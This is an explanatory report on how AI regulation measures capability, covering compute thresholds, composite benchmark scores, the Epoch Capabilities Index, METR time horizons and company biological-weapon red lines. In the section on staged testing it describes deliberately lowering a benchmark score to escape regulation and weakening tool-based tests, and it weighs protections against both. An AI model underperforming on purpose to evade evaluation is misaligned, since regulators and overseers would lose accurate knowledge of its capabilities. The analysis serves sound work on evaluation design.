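As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP will take 10^25 ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. With a threefold fall each year, it will take 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. A developer could then match a model that had just met a 10^25 FLOP cutoff while using too little compute to meet it.

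Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, although it uses the cost of running models rather than training them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5-fold. Ho and colleagues found that *b* in their equation rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. At constant capability, ln *F* must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 a year, which is about a sixfold fall in compute. Their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the three Llama generations gave different values of *k*. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by weighting some capability levels more than others.

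The best recent synthesis is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Ho reviewed the earlier estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate includes post-training improvements, which most earlier estimates captured poorly. Ho admits that the guess might change from day to day.

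| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, after one year | After three years | Time until what took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

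The three-year figure in the bottom row is not believable. A single Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, could perform 8 × 10^19 operations in about three days at full speed, and nobody will match a model like GPT-4 with so little compute. A high rate of progress may hold for one year at large scale but not for several years in a row or for very small training runs.

Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains do shrink at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and amount of training data. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times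 as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with little compute would then gain less from such advances than the average rate implies, and a fixed cutoff would become outdated more slowly. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from better data, which the experiments did not test.

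Even at the low end of Ho's range, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls eightfold in three years, nearly as much as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

Heim and Koessler list several reasons why regulators might raise a compute threshold over time rather than keep lowering it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, society may get better at defending itself against a given capability, and a lower threshold would cover more small developers and cost more to enforce. The right direction depends on whether the regulator wants the threshold to track a fixed capability, a fixed level of risk or the most advanced models of the day.

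### Reasoning training, distillation and compute after training

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 Epoch AI article by Somala, Ho and Krier. Developers have since come to rely on reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Somala, Ho and Krier guess that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. They think that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

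An operation count gives pretraining and reasoning training equal weight. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 9 × 10^23 for reasoning training, while another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for pretraining alone. The first model is probably much better at mathematics and programming, but its total of 9.9 × 10^24 is just under the European threshold, while the second model's is over it. The Transformer article suggests that regulators could also count reinforcement learning. The EU already does, and the example shows why that isn't enough. Somala, Ho and Krier doubt that simply updating the number would work, because nobody knows how much each kind of training contributes or how the kinds interact.

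Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates another gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. Meta used the method for the smaller Llama 4 models. Rules typically count the student's training compute but not the teacher's, so a student that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP would stay under the European threshold even if its teacher had taken 5 × 10^25. But a developer has to train the teacher first, and a threshold should catch that model. Distillation is therefore more of a problem for regulators tracking how a dangerous capability spreads than for those trying to detect when it first appears.

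Developers and users can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and choose the best, which uses compute that the laws don't count. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough compute after training. Tools such as web search and programming environments also help without adding to the training total. Any of this would be hard to include in a training threshold, because the developer of an open-weight model can't know how long each user will let it run.

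The count also leaves out most of the compute that companies spend on research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this with evidence from the stock market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies use much of the uncounted compute for experiments. Leaving experiments out is reasonable because they do not train the released model, but they are one way that companies learn to get more capability from each operation.

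### How to count operations

One of the two main ways to estimate training compute is to count six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. At 45% utilisation, the total is 1.09 × 10^25, which is just over it.

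Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For the same model, one method might therefore give 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^24. A difference of this size matters only for models close to the threshold.

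Deciding which operations to count can matter far more. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11. A count that includes the games is therefore about 540 times as large as one that includes only the learning. Erben and colleagues would count the games because they depended on the program's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model. They would leave out the compute used to produce a dataset that other developers could reuse. But the EU's definition counts the compute used to generate artificial data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 model was about a quarter as much as pretraining used.

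Expert opinion on which training compute to count has changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. In 2025, Heim and new co-authors recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, with an allowance for minor items.

A broad definition of training compute can overstate capability when developers merge two separately trained models into one. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the European threshold even though merging doesn't add the two models' capabilities together.

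### Models on the wrong side of the line

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOP, although outside estimates put a few others above that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45–148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. These figures are probably too low because the forecast uses a database that covers only notable models.

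Many models above 10^25 will be false positives under the EU's legal test, because they will no longer match the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, since 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If the forecast is right, by the end of 2028 even a threshold of 10^26 will cover at least twice as many models as they want.

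The EU also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level, and possibly another 126.

Capable models that fall below a compute threshold are harder to count, because regulators have less reason to look at them. According to Ho's review, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, but used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A threshold set between the two would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, despite their similar performance.

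Training compute may understate what specialised models can do. ESM3 is a family of models that can predict the structure and function of proteins and design new ones. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, report that training took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the European threshold. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge, subjectively, that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, so it is disputed whether ESM3 is a false negative, meaning a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

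Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to bring ESM3 under the EU's systemic-risk rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it exceeds 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, but ESM3 works with proteins. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, so it may be unable to use designation, the usual remedy for capable models below the threshold, on ESM3.

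Qureshi and colleagues also appear to attribute the reported compute figure to the wrong version of ESM3. They attribute it to the version that worries them most, the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. But at six operations per parameter per token, training that version on the 771 billion tokens they cite would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer to the reported figure. The largest version would have exceeded the threshold of 10^23 that President Biden's order set for biological models, while the free version would have been well below it.

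## How is a composite capability score built, and what can move it?

A composite score measures what a model can do rather than what went into training it, so it could flag a model like GPT-5, which outperforms some models trained with more compute. But somebody has to choose the tests, their weights and the cutoff, and any of these choices can change whether a model exceeds the cutoff.

### Choosing the tests

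Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their composite score for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as a way to apply the AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would accept a benchmark only if it is widely used, measures general capabilities, is open to the public and is cheap to run. As a rule of thumb, it should cost no more than $1,000 per model and take one skilled person no more than three days. They would also exclude saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. They count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

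The proposal suggests six benchmarks for the composite score. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond test knowledge and science, MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. The other two are subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which a model uses tools to work on software or machine-learning projects. The worked example uses only the first four, so it doesn't test how well a model carries out long tasks on a computer.

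The one-point rule for saturation is hard to meet. In the worked example, which uses early 2025 data, the three best HumanEval scores were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. HumanEval has 164 exercises, so the best model failed about five. The benchmark was not saturated under the rule, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by May 2025 it might no longer distinguish between the leading models. They would let the regulator assume a lower maximum score if some of a benchmark's answers are wrong.

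HumanEval and MATH level 5 are almost certainly saturated now, since OpenAI's small o3-mini model had already scored 95.2% on MATH level 5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation. GPQA Diamond had the most room for improvement, with a best score of 71.7%, but leading models have improved so much since then that it probably doesn't distinguish well between them anymore either.

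### Turning four scores into one

Hobbhahn and colleagues derive the weights by principal component analysis (PCA). Each model can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at science and programming too, so the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along that direction becomes its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this position as general capability.

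To calculate it, the regulator first collects the scores of many models on every benchmark. It then subtracts each benchmark's mean *m* and divides by its standard deviation *s*, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. PCA then gives each benchmark a loading *p*, which is its share in the direction of greatest spread. A model with results *x* gets

score = sum over all benchmarks of *p* × (*x* − *m*) ÷ *s*.

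Once the regulator has fixed *p*, *m* and *s*, the calculation reduces to a weighted sum. With results written as fractions (73.5% is 0.735), the weights in the example are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The regulator adds up the weighted results and subtracts 5.25.

A company can put its own results into this formula. For example, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, 47.6% on MATH level 5 and 90.2% on HumanEval, which gives a composite score of about 0.98 with rounded weights, or 0.993 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score as their illustrative cutoff. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator because it depends on law and policy as well as statistics.

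The four benchmarks count almost equally after standardisation, with shares between 23% and 26%. But a percentage point on GPQA Diamond raises the composite score 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval, mainly because the models' GPQA scores were closer together. The weights therefore depend on which models are in the table. If the regulator added several weak models that failed most of HumanEval, the spread of HumanEval scores would grow and each point would count for less.

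PCA also gives the most weight to benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose a regulator added a test of knowledge about biological weapons, and scores on it were only weakly correlated with scores on the other tests. The first component would give the new test little weight, even if that knowledge was the capability that worried the regulator most.

In the example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, so the composite leaves out nearly a third. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully shown the method to be interpretable, and that the components can change as new models and benchmarks appear.

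### What the worked example shows

Nine of the 33 models in the example, including GPT-4o, score at or above the cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, below the cutoff, although its training used almost four times the European compute threshold. If "high-impact" means matching GPT-4o, the compute threshold produces a false positive by including Llama, and the composite avoids that error.

Some models score very close to the cutoff. Mistral Large scores 0.942 and would cross the cutoff with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which is three or four of the benchmark's 198 questions. A model's result would typically move by about 3.5 points with a different random set of 198 similar questions, so chance in the choice of questions could determine whether a model this close crosses the cutoff.

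Mistakes in testing can cause much larger errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, gets −2.66, far below DeepSeek-V3's 1.83, because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing entries statistically, which may explain the MATH figure. They describe the example as a proof of concept with known failures and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous. The R1 result still matters for regulation, because an evaluator's error looks the same in the final score as a lack of ability.

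The simplified score averages the benchmark results and runs from 0 to 1. PCA already weighted the benchmarks nearly equally, so this changes little. A plain average puts the model on the same side of GPT-4o as the PCA score does in all 33 cases. The regulator can also openly set unequal weights if it thinks some skills matter more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when they remove benchmarks or models. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Dropping one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. A value of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models swapped places. Dropping two benchmarks gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing 30 of the 33 models at random gave an average of 0.81. They concluded that the method is robust enough for practical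 purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

A stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable legal results, because a regulator cares most about the models near the cutoff. Under the simplified version, Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 66.4%, Qwen2.5-72B 64.7% and GPT-4o 63.8%. Removing MATH level 5 raises these averages to 68.1%, 66.2% and 69.2%. Gemini and Qwen, two of the eight models that had beaten GPT-4o, would then fall below it, although most of the ranking would stay the same.

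### Cheaper testing, updates and cheating

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages. Models must first reach the 65% cutoff on MMLU-Pro, then score at least 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests and get a composite score. In the example, 19 of the 33 models would stop after MMLU-Pro, and none of the nine at or above the composite score cutoff would drop out early.

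However, staged testing makes cheating easier. For example, o3-mini scores 79.2% on MMLU-Pro and 3.11 on the composite. If its developer deliberately lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 15 points to avoid regulation, the composite score would still be about 2.7, far above the cutoff. Under staged testing, the same drop would end the evaluation.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several protections. The regulator would publish exact instructions for running each test, including how to prompt the model and how many runs to average. Companies would not be allowed to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose those that did. The regulator could also keep some questions hidden. Tests in which a model uses tools are harder to protect, because a company can give its model poor software.

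Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks and move the cutoff so that it still separates the most advanced models from the rest. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. If the cutoff were o1-preview's score, only two of the 33 models would reach it.

The formula also caps the score at 4.90, which a model would get with perfect results on all four benchmarks. That is only 1.8 above o3-mini's score. New benchmarks would let better models score higher but would also change the weights.

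### How weights decide cases

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the weights. Models A and B take four tests, and the cutoff is 70.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 72.5 | 68 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 75 | 72 | 71.75 | 71.4 |

The choice of weights matters most for models with uneven abilities. With equal weights, A and B both score above the threshold of 70, and A scores higher. If the second test counts twice as much as each of the others, A falls below the threshold, though its abilities haven't changed. A scores 50 on the second test and averages 80 on the other three, so its composite is below 70 whenever the second test has more than a third of the total weight. B scores above 70 on every test, so its composite stays above 70 whatever the weights.

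The same thing can happen with real models. Mistral Large beat GPT-4o by 8 points on MATH level 5 but trailed it on the other three benchmarks. Its equally weighted average is 0.35 points lower. If MATH level 5 counted for 30% and the other three shared the rest equally, Mistral Large would be ahead.

The right weights depend on what the law is meant to cover, so statistics can't settle them. If the second test in the table measures hacking and the law is about cyberattacks, there is a good case for letting A through, but equal weights are easier to defend if the law is about general capability. Composite indicators outside AI have the same problem. A company that narrowly misses the cutoff will have reason to dispute the weights.

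### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a complete table of scores, but developers rarely run all of their models on the same tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can work with missing scores. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so people can be compared even if they took different exams.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), of which Anthropic keeps an internal version, applies this idea to AI models. It uses the statistical model behind the capability scale of Ho and colleagues:

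expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Suppose a model has a capability of 150 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. The expected score is then 73%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, it is 27%.

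A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results, less than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. This was enough because the benchmarks overlapped. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has taken benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 link benchmarks 1 and 3. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value. A law that used the index would therefore have to make companies run enough benchmarks, or a company could avoid getting a score by running too few.

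The method also reduces the problem of saturation. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measures capability precisely, but only over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range less precisely. The index connects easy tests with hard ones, so a new benchmark can replace an old one that is no longer informative. The index has no maximum value, but it is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are.

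Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the composite score. Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions, while Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make the same questions count about twice as much.

### How precise is the index?

The error bars that Ho and colleagues drew around their estimates show how far a value can move before the fit to the data becomes 5% worse. They are not confidence intervals, and a regulator could not use them to work out the chance that a model is really above a cutoff.

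Other evidence suggests that small differences in score mean little. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly five points on the published index. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 at 150.00 on its medium reasoning setting and 149.63 on its high setting, although the high setting did better on both of the mathematics tests listed. A cutoff of exactly 150 would therefore cover GPT-5 at the medium setting but not at the high one.

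A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results. A model just under a legal cutoff could cross it because a competitor released a new model. Regulators could prevent this by freezing the benchmark difficulties and slopes for a set period.

Different analysts can also get different values. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses more benchmarks than Epoch AI does, leaves out eight that people find easy, and treats each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. Epoch AI publishes one value per model, using the model's best result on each benchmark. Both choices are reasonable, but a law would have to specify one.

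### What a score of 150 means

A model with an index value of 150 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, judged across many benchmarks. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is not a percentage, and a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

Converting a composite score into expected test results makes it more concrete. GPT-5, with a composite score of 150, solved 87% of the problems on a mock AIME mathematics exam and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. But models with the same composite score can perform differently on a given test. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o3 both had composite scores of about 144 at their high settings, yet GPT-5 mini solved 20% of the FrontierMath problems and o3 solved 10%.

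Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field, which is a serious limitation for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill. Ho and colleagues found a milder form of this among general models. Claude models did better than expected at programming and worse than expected at a test that uses images. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. The cyber index includes tests that the general index lacks, and would suit a law about hacking better.

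Researchers disagree about whether the scale has equal steps. Epoch AI says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, the index is a poor basis for saying that progress has doubled in speed. A legal cutoff depends less on equal steps, since it only requires the index to rank models correctly.

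### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports capability in a more familiar unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

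chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete half of its attempts at two-hour tasks and 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks.

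Using human time makes the result easier to understand, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is broadly true, except for tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, which hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

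The human times are also imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single model's horizon, which is what a legal threshold would have to use.

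### Running out of hard tasks

Time horizon estimates had become very uncertain by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Legal limits of one working day and one working week would both have fallen within that range.

The table shows how METR's estimate for this model changes under other reasonable assumptions.

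| Assumption | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | About 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | About 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |

In the third row, a model that never failed an easy task would get a shorter horizon than the real Opus 4.6, even though it would be better. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and stretch it towards longer tasks. A company could therefore bring its model under a 10-hour limit by making it more reliable on easy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's curves all have the same steepness, which avoids much of this problem.

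In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its calculations, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This change was smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main problem. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and few were close to that length. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can conclude only that the model's horizon is long.

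METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn, it relied mainly on one task, about training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR published in November 2026. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but a person has to mark them, so the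 results are harder for outsiders to reproduce.

### How people misread the hours

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though many people take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

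The hours also measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic marking, unlike most jobs, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any profession. Yet people who share the chart often suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

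Readers also tend to ignore the error bars. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the high value for Opus 4.6 did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. METR's David Rein responded to such readings, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Converting one capability measure into another can mislead. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts METR's horizons fairly well, so people have used index values to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, such estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing tidy test tasks with messier real work. A regulator that set a limit in hours would have to specify which kind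 of work it meant.

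## How is a red-line capability tested, and how sure is the answer?

A red line, unlike a compute cutoff or a composite score, describes the dangerous capability itself. Almost anyone can understand a rule that an AI model must not help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing whether a particular model would give that help is much harder, because no company can let novices try to make such a weapon. Companies instead test related skills and then have to judge how much the results prove.

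### One red line in three versions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a red line for help with biological weapons. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
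| How much help | Significant help | Meaningful help | "Uplift" in reference scenarios |
| Compared with what | No stated baseline | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What harm | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Second red line | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or making a biological threat without human help | A lower line, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm |

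All three companies worry about a model that lets people without much expertise do what only specialists could do before. But some cases would fall under one company's wording and not another's. For example, a rich group with no scientists would count as novices under OpenAI's threshold, but might have too many resources to fall under Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI compares each new model with the tools available in 2021. If it used the previous model as the baseline instead, each model might offer only slightly more help than the last, and none would ever cross the threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a later baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' models can still affect which safeguards are applied after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google may both accept weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly capable model with less protection.

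None of the three thresholds defines "significant", "meaningful" or "uplift" numerically. Google acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the new lower line but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a similar commentary, finds OpenAI's biological threshold unclear.

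Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen early could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This is a good argument about measurement, but without tests specified in advance, nobody outside the company can predict a result from the threshold's wording. Anthropic accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

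### The call for international red lines

Company red lines apply only to the companies that adopt them. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former heads of government and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. The signatories urged governments to agree on strongly enforced international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human approval, but left the list for governments to negotiate.

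Some opposition to this kind of agreement is political. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He was speaking about global governance in general rather than about the call.

A more practical objection is that people can sign a call for red lines while disagreeing about where every line should go. Supporters can answer that arms-control treaties also start from general aims, with negotiators working out definitions and inspections later. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons in general terms, has never had an inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

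### From a sentence to a decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, shows how OpenAI got from the wording of its "High" biological threshold to a decision about the model.

The threshold concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they could not otherwise get. OpenAI first had to decide what stops novices today. It hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how people pick up through practice and rarely write down. If the main obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials, the tests measure the wrong thing.

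OpenAI then chose four tests of laboratory knowledge. In the virology test, each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the true ones and no others. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the model must fix serious errors in published laboratory procedures. The third test has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures from scientists who had carried them out. All four tests rest on the assumption that a model that answers written questions well could also guide a beginner through real laboratory work. OpenAI has some evidence on this from earlier laboratory studies, and also uses outside testers and people who try to misuse the model.

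Next, each test needed a cutoff. For three of them, OpenAI used the score that would beat about 80% of the experts who took the test.

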